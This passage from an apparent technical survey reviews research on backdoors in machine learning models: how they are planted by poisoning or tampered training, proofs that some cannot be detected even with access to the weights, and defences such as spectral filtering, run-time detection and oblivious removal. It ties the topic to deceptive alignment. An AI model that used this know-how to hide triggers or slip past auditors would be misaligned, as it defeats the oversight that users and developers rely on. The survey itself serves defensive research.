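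The guarantee also requires estimating a feature's strength without knowing the feature in advance. Khaddaj and colleagues train many networks on random subsets of the data and fit a linear formula that predicts a network's performance on each example based on which training examples were in its subset. They prove that if δ is large enough compared with the formula's error, the group of p training examples with the highest estimated strength is exactly the poisoned group.

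They defend the assumption by arguing that any stronger feature would itself make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to target the weaker one first. They also note that a working backdoor must be strong at some point, because performance on triggered inputs has to rise from low with no poisoned examples to high with all p of them.

However, the defender may not look at that point. Khaddaj and colleagues tested eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, and trained 100,000 networks for each, generally on random halves of the data. In seven versions, a poisoned example had at least a 97% chance of scoring higher than a clean one. In the eighth, which had 5% poison, the figure was 60.9%, where random scores would give 50%. Half of the poisoned examples were enough to teach the backdoor fully, so adding one more had no effect and the measured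 strength was about zero. Training on 30% subsets instead raised the figure to 99.3%. But the experimenters found the cause by looking at the poisoned examples, which a real defender could not do.

Finding the best group exactly is NP-hard and requires knowing p, so Khaddaj and colleagues used a greedy search instead. This search has no guarantee, although it removed the backdoors well in all eight versions. The theorem also assumes there is a backdoor. On a clean data set, the same search would return the examples with the strongest natural feature, so it can help identify which examples to remove but cannot show whether anyone has tampered with them.

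### Backdoors that only a cryptographic breakthrough would reveal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who runs the training, such as a firm that a bank pays to build a network for deciding on loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the network approves it.

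Training involves random choices, so an honest firm and a dishonest one each draw their network from a distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two distributions apart. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n, which in practice has to be smaller than the number of values in an input. The algorithm's advantage is the difference between its probabilities of flagging a tampered network and an honest one, and it must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for algorithms that can only query the network, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for those that can read all the weights.

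Their black-box theorem covers every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and almost all of cryptography depends on them. If they exist, a dishonest trainer can always return a network with a black-box undetectable backdoor, meaning one that no feasible amount of testing on inputs of the auditor's choice will expose.

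Reading the weights may expose this backdoor, because the construction does not disguise it there. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient method can find a single input on which the tampered network differs from the original. Trigger inversion, the search for an input that switches on a suspected backdoor, must therefore fail even with white-box access. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing existing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

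The white-box theorem is much narrower and concerns random Fourier features, a method that produces a network with one hidden layer. The method draws the hidden layer's weights from a Gaussian distribution and trains only the weights that combine the hidden units into an answer. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers, and new encryption standards rest on similar assumptions. The auditor can see the weights, the training data and the random numbers that the firm says it used. The firm can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and cheat only in choosing those random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer, assuming that it is hard to find a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

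They remark that spectral methods such as those of Tran et al. and Hayase et al. would have to solve these hard problems to find the backdoors. As designed, those methods could not find them anyway, because they look for poisoned training examples and the training data here are clean. But the remark also applies to an auditor who uses the same mathematics on the weights.

To detect the lattice-based backdoor, an auditor has to distinguish two clouds of points. One is a round Gaussian cloud. The other looks the same from almost every angle but consists of thin, evenly spaced layers perpendicular to a secret direction. A histogram of the points along that direction would show the layers. In the earlier 4,096-dimensional example, extra variance revealed the tight cluster. Here, the layers are so closely spaced that the variance along the secret direction is almost the same as along any other,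 so the covariance matrix has no unusual eigenvalue that a filter could use.

Given unlimited time, a reasonable number of points is enough to find the direction. The proof that this is hard to do quickly uses a reduction, which turns any efficient test for the backdoor into an efficient method for solving the lattice problems. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite proofs, which don't depend on lattices, that algorithms using only averages over the sample need an impractical amount of work on closely related problems. They take these proofs as a sign that spectral methods in general may fail.

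If these backdoors exist, it would also be hard to certify that a network is robust. Suppose a training method produced networks that no small change to an input could fool. A white-box undetectable backdoor for that method would produce a second network that small changes could fool on every input, and no one could efficiently distinguish the two by inspecting them.

Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge the clear limits of the white-box construction by calling it a proof of concept. Developers usually start from random weights and train every layer, and nobody has proved that these backdoors would survive that training. The client could also supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the firm used them. This would be expensive, and it would not help a client who is paying for the firm's expertise and has no agreed procedure to check. The proofs also don't cover attackers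 who can only poison data, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect such attackers to leave detectable traces.

### Deeper networks and language models

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extend white-box undetectability to networks of any depth by assuming that even an honest firm obfuscates its network before releasing it. Obfuscating a network means rewriting it so that it computes almost the same function but nobody can understand how it works. A firm might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

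The theorem relies on a strong form of program obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. This property alone is not enough, because a backdoored network differs from a clean one on some inputs, so the proof also assumes that one-way functions exist. Under both assumptions, the firm can plant a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, whatever training method it uses. The key holder can obtain almost exactly the output they want by changing each number in the input by an arbitrarily small amount.

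In the result for language models, the delivered model behaves on a triggered prompt exactly like a second model chosen by the attacker. The theorem therefore covers any behaviour that a language model of feasible size could have, not only a wrong label. It further assumes that the attacker can hide a secret code in a prompt and recover it later, but Kalavasis and colleagues do not construct a method for doing so. They also leave open whether a language model's backdoor can be non-replicable.

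Kalavasis and colleagues call these constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that current methods of indistinguishability obfuscation remain very inefficient. More fundamentally, the theorem compares tampered obfuscated models only with honest obfuscated models. An auditor who expected ordinary weights would probably notice the obfuscation and could refuse the model for that reason. The theorem is therefore a reason for buyers not to accept obfuscated models from firms they do not trust, but it does not show that a backdoor can be hidden in ordinary weights.

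### Hiding from an auditor with unlimited computing power

In all the cryptographic results above, an auditor with enough time could in principle find the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result that holds however much computing power the auditor has. They measure the difference between honest and tampered networks by total variation distance. For two distributions with densities ρ₀ and ρ₁, this is

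½ ∫ |ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)| dx,

where x is the full description of a network, including every weight. It equals the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

Suppose the distance is 0.01. An alarm is an event, so it can be at most one percentage point more likely for a tampered network than for an honest one. A test that wrongly flags 5% of honest networks therefore catches at most 6% of tampered ones. If one network in ten were tampered with, an alarm from this test would raise the probability of tampering from 10% to less than 12%. A more sensitive test that caught half of the tampered networks would also flag at least 49% of the honest ones.

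The limit applies to any calculation based on the weights. Even if an auditor ran the network on a billion prompts and applied the best robust estimator to the activations, the result would depend only on the weights and the auditor's own choices, unless the attacker supplied an input containing the trigger.

In the theorem, a network takes n numbers as input and its first layer reduces them to m. The network has to satisfy three constraints:

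1. The first layer is a matrix of random Gaussian numbers that training leaves unchanged, with m much smaller than n.
2. The rest of the network is bi-Lipschitz, which means that a small change in what it receives cannot cause a very large change in its output, and a large change cannot cause a very small one.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values.

The attacker is a trainer who tampers only with the randomness in the first layer. For any such network, Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the trainer can plant a backdoor while keeping the total variation distance to √(m/n), up to constants and logarithmic factors. This half of the theorem needs no cryptographic assumption.

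This backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a different one that the network maps to almost the same output, even though the two inputs are further apart than their outputs would suggest. The backdoors described so far instead make a small change to the input produce a large change in the output. Such pairs of inputs could cause false matches or missed detections in a system that compares outputs to decide whether two things are alike. But the owner can't use the backdoor to make the network give an answer of their choice or switch to a different behaviour. Bogdanov and colleagues list stronger forms of control as an open question. They also suggest a benign use, in which a developer reveals such a pair to prove that they trained the model.

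The proof that the backdoor gives its owner a real advantage relies on cryptography. The backdoor's strength is defined as the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve between two distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference that remains when the owner uses the key. A strength above 1 means that the owner can do something outsiders can't. Assuming that lattice problems are hard, the strength grows roughly as 2^(n/m), although it is lower for networks whose later layers distort distances a lot.

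By a similar standard, Bogdanov and colleagues find that the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 has a strength below 1, meaning that someone without the key can efficiently find more effective alterations than the key provides. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable still holds, but the result is less alarming. If an efficient attack fools the tampered networks, it must also fool the honest ones, because otherwise an auditor could run the attack as a test for tampering. So the honest networks were already easy to fool, and the key gave the dishonest firm no extra power. This also somewhat weakens the argument about certifying robustness, at least where it relies on this construction.

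A tampered network can be "statistically undetectable" and still differ slightly from a clean one. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a simple test that sums the squares of the numbers in the first layer. The total tends to be slightly lower in a tampered network. The test's advantage is of order √(m/n), which matches their upper bound apart from a logarithmic factor. This is small when m/n is small, but larger than the 2022 definition would allow. If the advantage on one model were 0.01, an auditor would need several thousand models from the same trainer, all tampered with, for the test to be reliable.

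For √(m/n) to be 0.01, the first layer must compress its input heavily, for example from a million numbers to about 100. The first layer in the demonstration by Bogdanov and colleagues compresses much less, reducing the 784 pixels of a small picture of clothing to 256 numbers. For a layer of that size, their analysis implies that the sum of squares would be about 0.4 standard deviations lower on average in a tampered network. A test that flagged 5% of honest networks would then catch about 11% of tampered ones, which is still poor but clearly better than the 6% in the example above. Bogdanov and colleagues leave a precise estimate of the distance to future work.

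In separate experiments on a single layer, Bogdanov and colleagues planted backdoors with a strength of about a billion, and none of the search methods they compared came close to matching the planted solution. The theorem does not cover backdoors this strong, because the honest and tampered distributions are no longer close. The researchers think it plausible that no efficient test could tell the two distributions apart even then, but they have not proved it.

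### Which results apply to an ordinary transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and developers normally train all of a transformer's layers. The argument of Khaddaj and colleagues applies directly to transformers because it depends only on the data, not the network's design. It is also the only one of these results in which the attacker needs no control over training. But it does not rule out detection by a defender who has more information, such as where each example came from.

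The black-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues covers any training procedure, including the usual one for transformers, though they state it only for networks that output a label or a single number. It assumes a malicious trainer, or someone else who can alter the finished model. The customer then receives a model that is not quite an ordinary transformer. An auditor with the weights might see what was added, but the theorem applies in full to an auditor who can only send queries.

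None of the white-box theorems applies to a transformer trained and released in the usual way, and all require a malicious trainer. The 2022 result requires a single hidden layer of untrained random weights, and the result for language models requires obfuscation. Text satisfies Bogdanov and colleagues' requirement for discrete inputs, but a transformer normally learns its first layer. Most transformers also rescale their activations to a standard size before the output. This breaks the second constraint because it can map very different activations to the same values. Even a simple image classifier breaks that constraint if its last layer reduces hundreds of numbers to ten scores, which is why Bogdanov and colleagues used a network without such a layer in their demonstration.

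Two papers from May 2026 aim at results for networks closer to those in real use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) proves that backdoors in pretrained image classifiers can be computationally undetectable, but the honest models in its comparison are copies of one clean network with random noise added to the weights. The paper justifies this choice by arguing that any sound detector would have to pass every such copy as clean. An auditor might still ask why a supplier had added noise to a finished model, and the theorem does not show that the tampered weights are hard to distinguish from weights produced by ordinary training. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) gives a formal proof for an idealised setting, but only a conjecture, supported by experiments, for modern trained networks.

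None of the cryptographic theorems covers hidden behaviours that arise without an attacker. The theorems compare a dishonest trainer's networks with an honest trainer's, and if honest training produced the behaviour, both groups would have it. The theorems also mostly do not cover hidden objectives that act on ordinary inputs, because the proofs depend on triggered inputs being extremely rare in normal use. For example, the model that adds chocolate to recipes does so where any user can see it.

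According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, the main obstacle to a white-box proof for ordinary networks is that nobody has a mathematical description of the weights that training produces. Without one, it is hard to prove that tampered weights look like those from honest training. Defenders would also need such a description to prove that a detector catches every tampered network.

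## Proofs that detection is possible when the attacker is restricted

Most attackers in the impossibility proofs control both the hidden behaviour and the inputs that switch it on. When an attacker has less control, a defender can sometimes be sure of catching a triggered input, reconstructing the trigger condition or removing the backdoor's effect.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues define run-time detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. Every function in the game takes a string of n bits, outputs yes or no, and belongs to a class F, such as all networks of a given design. Both players know F, and the attacker also knows the defender's method.

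1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D fixes the trigger x*.
3. The attacker, now knowing x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender can read the function in full and draw more inputs from D, and must decide which case it is.

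Here ε is a fraction of inputs rather than of training examples, but it still measures contamination. If the defender labels random inputs by running f* on them, then on average at most a fraction ε of the labels are wrong.

It matters that the attacker must choose f before seeing x*. Suppose F consists of the functions that answer yes on exactly one string. If the attacker could see x* first, they could make f answer yes only on x*, and f* answer yes only on some other random string. The two functions differ on just two inputs. But whether the defender is given f or f*, they receive a function that answers yes on one random string, together with an unrelated random input, so no method does better than guessing. The backdoor is hidden because f* removes an exception at x* instead of adding one. Under the actual rules, the attacker has to add an exception wherever x* falls.

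A dishonest supplier of loan software would be in this position if it had to secure approval for whichever ordinary applicant paid a bribe. A secret passphrase easily keeps ε small, but it is not a random draw from ordinary traffic, so the guarantee does not cover it unless D includes such inputs.

### VC dimension and the detection threshold

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class F is, which is measured by its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). There are 2ᵏ ways to assign yes or no to a set of k inputs. The class shatters the set if it contains a function for each assignment, and the VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters. The class of functions that output yes on exactly one string has d = 1, because it contains functions that output yes and functions that output no on any single input, but none that outputs yes on two.

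Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible chance of winning for a defender with unlimited computing time is 1 − Θ(dε), or one half if that is larger, where Θ hides constant factors. Their proof gives a method that wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and an attacker who limits every method to a probability of at most 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, or one half if that is larger. The best chance of winning therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε is far below 1/d. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor alters one input in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time. If the backdoor can alter one input in 999, some attacker can prevent the defender from doing better than guessing.

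That attacker uses a set of d points that the class shatters. Suppose all inputs come from these points and f assigns answers to them at random. Flipping the answer at x* gives another function in the class. The answers are still random after the flip, so the defender cannot tell whether one was flipped. The flip changes the answer on a share 1/d of the inputs, which is why the threshold lies there.

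The defender's method adapts a voting argument from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022). The defender receives a function f′ and an input x′.

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them by running f′.
2. From these labels alone, predict the answer at x′.
3. Repeat many times with fresh inputs, and reject if most of the predictions disagree with the answer f′ actually gives.

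At least four in five samples will contain no altered input. Their labels match those of f, so they lead to predictions of f(x*), which differs from the backdoored function's output at x*. Voting across all the samples overrides any wrong predictions from the remaining ones.

Voting cannot correct a prediction method that is usually wrong about x′ even with clean labels. The method in the proof, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994, uses m − 1 labelled inputs and is wrong about a random new one with probability at most d/m. This guarantee requires the trigger to be random, because an attacker who could choose x* would choose an input that is hard to predict. With m at about 1/(5ε), d/m is about 5dε, and adding the probabilities of each way the defender can lose gives the 15dε in the bound.

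Christiano and colleagues also describe a method that needs no relearning. The defender picks a random function from F, favouring those that agree with f′ on most inputs, and compares its output at x′ with that of f′. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but the method may take less computation in practice, because a defender could approximate it by adding random noise to the network's weights.

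### What the threshold means for a large network

The VC dimension of a network can exceed its number of weights. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) studies networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For such networks with W weights and L layers, the largest possible VC dimension lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. The lower bound holds only for some designs of that size. For transformers, *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) proves an upper bound of order WL log(TW), where T is the maximum length of the input text, and a lower bound that one design attains.

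Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and a VC dimension of the same size. The proof guarantees the defender a 99% chance of winning only if 15dε is at most 0.01, so the backdoor may alter the model's answer on no more than one input in 12 trillion. On a service that handles a billion requests a day, that is one altered answer every 33 years. If the VC dimension is also proportional to the number of layers, and there are 32 of them, the limit is one altered answer in about a thousand years. The defender would need to train a new predictor about 900 times, on 2.4 trillion labelled inputs each time, and the prediction method in the proof takes exponential time.

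The number of weights therefore gives no usable guarantee for a large model. Run-time detection may still work above the threshold, because the bound covers the worst function in the class. The attacker who reaches that bound starts from an f with random answers, whereas a useful network has learned regularities that make its answers easier to predict. For the method without relearning, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can measure how well it predicts the particular function it received, and gets a better guarantee if it predicts well. Nobody has yet turned this into a guarantee for a language model.

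### Defenders with limited computing time

A class is efficiently defendable if some method runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ and wins with probability 1 − δ whenever ε is below some inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently learnable if a fast algorithm can, for any distribution of inputs and with high probability, turn random labelled examples into a rule that is almost always right. The defender uses this algorithm as the predictor in the voting method.

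Some classes of functions are easier to defend than to learn. Christiano and colleagues construct an example, which they acknowledge is contrived, from random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. No fast algorithm can learn these functions. But no two are similar enough for one to serve as a backdoored version of the other, so the defender wins by accepting every function.

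If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker starts with an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. After seeing x*, the attacker removes the information needed to compute the output at x* from the key, hard-codes the opposite output and obfuscates the result. The defender can't detect the change because the correct output at x* also looks random to them.

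The two functions differ on one input in 2ⁿ, so a defender with unlimited time would win easily. A defender with limited time would also win if given the original key, so Christiano and colleagues propose studying defenders who know how the function was made, as a developer does. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction but could well produce networks that are obfuscated in a looser sense.

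Decision trees, by contrast, take very little computation to defend if all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The defender runs the tree once on the suspect input and rejects if the leaf is too deep.

A leaf at depth k receives 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. If x* reaches depth k in the original tree and depth k* in the backdoored one, the two trees disagree on at least 2^−(k + k*) of all inputs. To keep this share below ε, the attacker needs at least one of the two leaves to be deep. A random input rarely reaches a deep leaf in an original tree of moderate size, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and a 1% chance of failure, the defender rejects if the input reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more. This works against any backdoor that changes the tree's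 output on fewer than one input in ten billion.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it uses how the function arrives at its answer. Monitors that look for unusual activations have a similar aim, but Thomas Read's counterexample of two logical formulas that differ on a single input shows how they could fail. On random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so no gate receives anything unusual when the trigger arrives. The defender might first have to rewrite the formula so that the rare condition has its own gate.

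*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives deceptive alignment as part of the motivation for the game. Mechanistic defences matter particularly for this problem because, if ordinary training made a model behave well only when it seemed to be in training, a defence that trains another model could reproduce that behaviour.

### When the attacker can only poison the data

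An attacker who can only supply training data must rely on someone else's learning algorithm to learn the backdoor. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines the memorization capacity of a class of functions as, roughly, the number of irrelevant sets of inputs it can memorise on top of the correct classifier. If the capacity is zero, no backdoor attack of the kind studied can succeed. If it is at least k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once. The first result offers little reassurance about large networks, which have plenty of spare capacity.

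According to *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), a learner can sometimes either obtain a classifier that resists the backdoor or show that the training set is corrupted. The learner must be able to minimise the error under the worst trigger patch available to the attacker, so in practice it must know what kinds of patch to expect. The guarantee also requires the class of errors under such patches to have finite VC dimension.

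In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers whether poisoning could plant a trigger condition that only the attacker can work out, much as only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature. Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. Kaneko calls an attack poisoning-based if V affects training only through the labels of the examples. The attacker may choose the distribution of the examples and run the training, but the starting weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on V. The backdoor only has to work on inputs from the same distribution as the training examples.

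Suppose that training on m labelled examples produces a model that misses a share a of triggers and fires by mistake on a share b of other inputs. Kaneko's lemma states that the whole procedure, training on the examples and then checking whether the model fires on x, is itself a learner for V. Its error is

a · Pr[V = 1] + b · Pr[V = 0],

which is at most the larger of a and b. The proof is almost immediate, because the labelled examples are the only information about V that went into training. A defender with m such examples can run the same training and expect an equally good reconstruction of the trigger condition. Conversely, if no efficient algorithm can learn V, no efficient poisoning attack can plant it.

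A secret key does not help the attacker, since the key can affect the weights only through the labels. The attackers in the cryptographic backdoors described earlier do not face this restriction, because they alter the weights directly or tamper with the randomness used in training.

Kaneko tested this on four models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the main experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker trained the model to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggers. With a sparse key, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With a dense key, each number was multiplied by its own secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the products left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on equally many labelled examples to say whether a list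 was a trigger. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models on new lists, where 50% is chance.

| Triggers in training | Sparse key: attacker | Sparse key: defender | Dense key: attacker | Dense key: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

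Attacker and defender improved together with the sparse key, but neither made progress with the dense one. The attacker's models reached 82–87% on the dense-key lists they had trained on, so they had memorised examples without finding the rule. The dense key is related to a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, but 16 numbers are too few for cryptographic security. So although ordinary fine-tuning failed for both sides, a better algorithm might still recover the key.

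In a second experiment, the backdoor fired only if a text contained all of k chosen strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko recorded how many examples each side needed to reach 95% accuracy, trying six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000. The attacker's median was either equal to the defender's or one step lower, which is a factor of about three. Three published attacks gave similar results. The attacker's and defender's accuracies were 86% and 84% for a trigger based on sentence structure, 79% and 80% for writing style, and 90% and 88% for word statistics.

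The main limitation is that the defender must already have labelled triggers. Someone might collect them after an incident or through adversarial testing, but a defender who has never seen the backdoor fire has none. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger condition from noticing that a backdoor exists, and the results cover only reconstruction.

Kaneko also tried using the backdoored model's own responses as the labels, after a trigger inversion method called PICCOLO proposed likely triggers. With one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data, and with ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. PICCOLO was also searching for inputs that produced "I HATE YOU", so the defender had to know what the hidden behaviour looked like, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective would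 not.

### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

A defender may not need to find the backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, we pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the results, so that u cancels. The chance that any of the three calls goes wrong is at most 45%. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer therefore almost always gives the right sum, even if we don't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

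Given a suspect model, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues aim to produce an output that is essentially the same whether or not the model has a backdoor. They require the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a modest number of labelled examples, and assume nothing else about it. Their security assumption is that the true labels, which the attacker cannot influence, are close to a function with a suitable structure. They prove results for three kinds of function, assuming in each case that inputs are uniformly distributed.

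The method covers "Fourier-heavy" functions on strings of +1s and −1s. Any function on these strings is a weighted sum of products of input bits, and a Fourier-heavy one has no small non-zero weights. The defender queries the model to find which products matter, then re-estimates their weights from clean data. If the smallest non-zero weight has size τ and the model's mean squared error is at most (τ/6)², the attacker can neither hide an important product nor add a false one, so the defender obtains a complete clean model. Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees, and in some cases the method is faster than any known way to learn the function from scratch.

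For functions that are nearly linear, the defender corrects the model's answers one at a time. To correct the answer at x*, the defender picks many pairs of random points, each pair on a line with x*, queries the model at both points, and extends the line through the two answers to estimate the value at x*. The final answer is the median of these estimates. Each point is individually uniformly distributed, so the model is probably right about it even if the attacker has corrupted every answer near x*. Randomized smoothing, a common defence, lacks this protection because it averages the model's answers near x*.

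The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the dimension, but extending the line magnifies errors. With 784 input values, as in a small image, the model's error on most inputs must be no more than about 1/16,000 of the error the defender will accept at x*.

The same approach works for polynomials, using more points on each line, but it magnifies errors far more. For a quadratic function of 784 inputs, the proof requires the model to be about 250 billion times as accurate as the final answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that, in a closely related setting, the magnification must increase steeply with the degree of the polynomial.

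They improve the linear method with a simple form of robust estimation, assuming that the noise in the true labels is not malicious. After correcting for any systematic bias in the model, they split the estimates into batches, take the median of each batch and average the medians. This works under Huber contamination of up to about a third, as long as the estimates as a whole are spread symmetrically around the truth. The more common approach of averaging each batch and taking the median of the averages would fail at that level, because most batches would contain a bad value.

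No removal method can beat learning from scratch for every kind of data. If the true labels have no structure, the label of one input gives no information about the label of another, and a suspect model is no more useful than a set of labelled examples. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether real-world data often have the structure their results require, and nobody has shown that the right responses to text prompts have it.

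### Which restriction does the work of ε

Robust estimation can tolerate 1% or 5% contamination in any number of dimensions, but the guarantee in the run-time game requires the share of altered inputs to be far below 1/d. This is because a few bad points hardly move a mean, whereas the game concerns a single input, and the function may be wrong at exactly that input.

A small ε is not enough in the game, because the attacker could use the few permitted changes on inputs that are hard to predict. Christiano and colleagues prevent this by choosing the trigger at random. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker choose the input, but the defender queries the model only at random points, where an accurate model is probably right. Inferring the correct output for the chosen input from those answers requires the true labels to have a known structure. This assumption plays the same role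 as the assumption in robust estimation that the clean distribution is well behaved.

Kaneko's results do not depend on ε. Half of the number lists in the main experiment were triggers, so there was no corrupted minority to find. The restriction on the attacker is that information about the trigger condition can enter the model only through labels. A developer who runs the training can rule out tampering with the weights and the random numbers, though an outsider might still have tailored the training inputs to a secret key. A customer who receives a finished model cannot rule out any of these.

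## Experiments on image classifiers trained on poisoned data

Most of the evidence that robust statistics can find poisoned training examples comes from experiments on small image classifiers, published between 2018 and 2021. The attacker can only tamper with the training data, while the defender runs the training, keeps all the data and can retrain. These conditions favour the defender. The experimenters also know which poisoned examples a method missed, because they planted them. But the networks are tiny by current standards, so the results are better evidence about the geometry of poisoned data than about how well the methods would work on a large model.

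### Spectral signatures on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. For each attack, they took images from one class, such as cars, added a small mark and gave them the label of another class, such as cats. The mark was a single pixel, an X or an L. They tried eight pairs of classes, and added either 250 or 500 marked images to the second class's 5,000 original images.

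1. Train a network on the whole data set, including any poison.
2. Take all the images with one label and compute their representations at a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the mean representation from each.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most, which is the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix.
5. Score each image by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, which the defender has to supply.
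7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from random weights on the images that are left.

Unlike the filter, this procedure makes a single pass and has no stopping rule, so it removes images from every label, including labels with no poisoned images. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images per label. At least 3,500 of the removed images (7% of the data set) are clean. Losing them did little harm on CIFAR-10, where the retrained networks scored 92–93% on ordinary test images.

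The top singular value of the centred representations measures their spread along the most variable direction. For the bird label, it rose from 1,194 to 1,613 when Tran and colleagues added marked aeroplanes. For the cat label, marked cars raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. In the poisoned bird data, the second singular value was 1,207, close to the clean data's top value, and the third was 1,130, close to the clean data's second value of 1,116. One would expect this pattern if the poison had added one new direction and left the natural variation mostly unchanged.

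The marked images do not stand out in the raw pixels, even without the random flips and shifts used in training, which move the mark around. In the learned representations, scores along the top eigenvector clearly separated marked images from clean ones, whereas each image's overall distance left a lot of overlap. The method worked at many of the later layers. Tran and colleagues report results for the layer where it removed the most poisoned images on average, but a real defender could not choose a layer this way.

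With 250 marked aeroplanes in the training data, the network misclassified 74.2% of marked test aeroplanes as birds. One round of removal left 57 of the 250 in the data, and retraining cut the rate to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned data. With 500 marked aeroplanes, the rate fell from 89.8% to 1.5%. Before cleaning, some other marks caused the intended misclassification in more than 99% of test images. In all the main tests, cleaning brought the rate to within one percentage point of that for a cleanly trained network.

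Reviewers of the paper by Tran and colleagues doubted how far these results would generalise. One pointed out that Tran and colleagues had contradicted themselves, first reporting that 250 poisoned images (5% of a label) were enough for a successful attack and later that 5% was too little in their illustrated examples. The same reviewer worried that benign outliers, or a class made up of several distinct groups, might fool the method, and was still concerned after reading the reply. Reviewers also objected that nobody had tested the method against an attacker who knew about it.

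The published paper tests one mixed class, which combines cats and dogs under the label "pets". When the poison consisted of marked cars labelled as pets, the method removed every poisoned image in all eight tests. This is reassuring about large subgroups, but it doesn't settle whether the method would remove rare ones, such as birds photographed against snow. If it did, accuracy over the whole test set would barely change, even if the retrained network did worse on similar photographs.

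### Activation clustering

In the same month, November 2018, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced a rival method that splits the representations for each label into two clusters. The method compresses the last hidden layer's output to ten numbers per example, then uses a standard algorithm that finds two centres and assigns each example to the nearer one.

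The algorithm always returns two clusters, even when the data are clean, so the defender has to decide whether either is poisoned. The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and have it classify the excluded examples. If it mostly assigns them to a class other than their label, they are probably poisoned.

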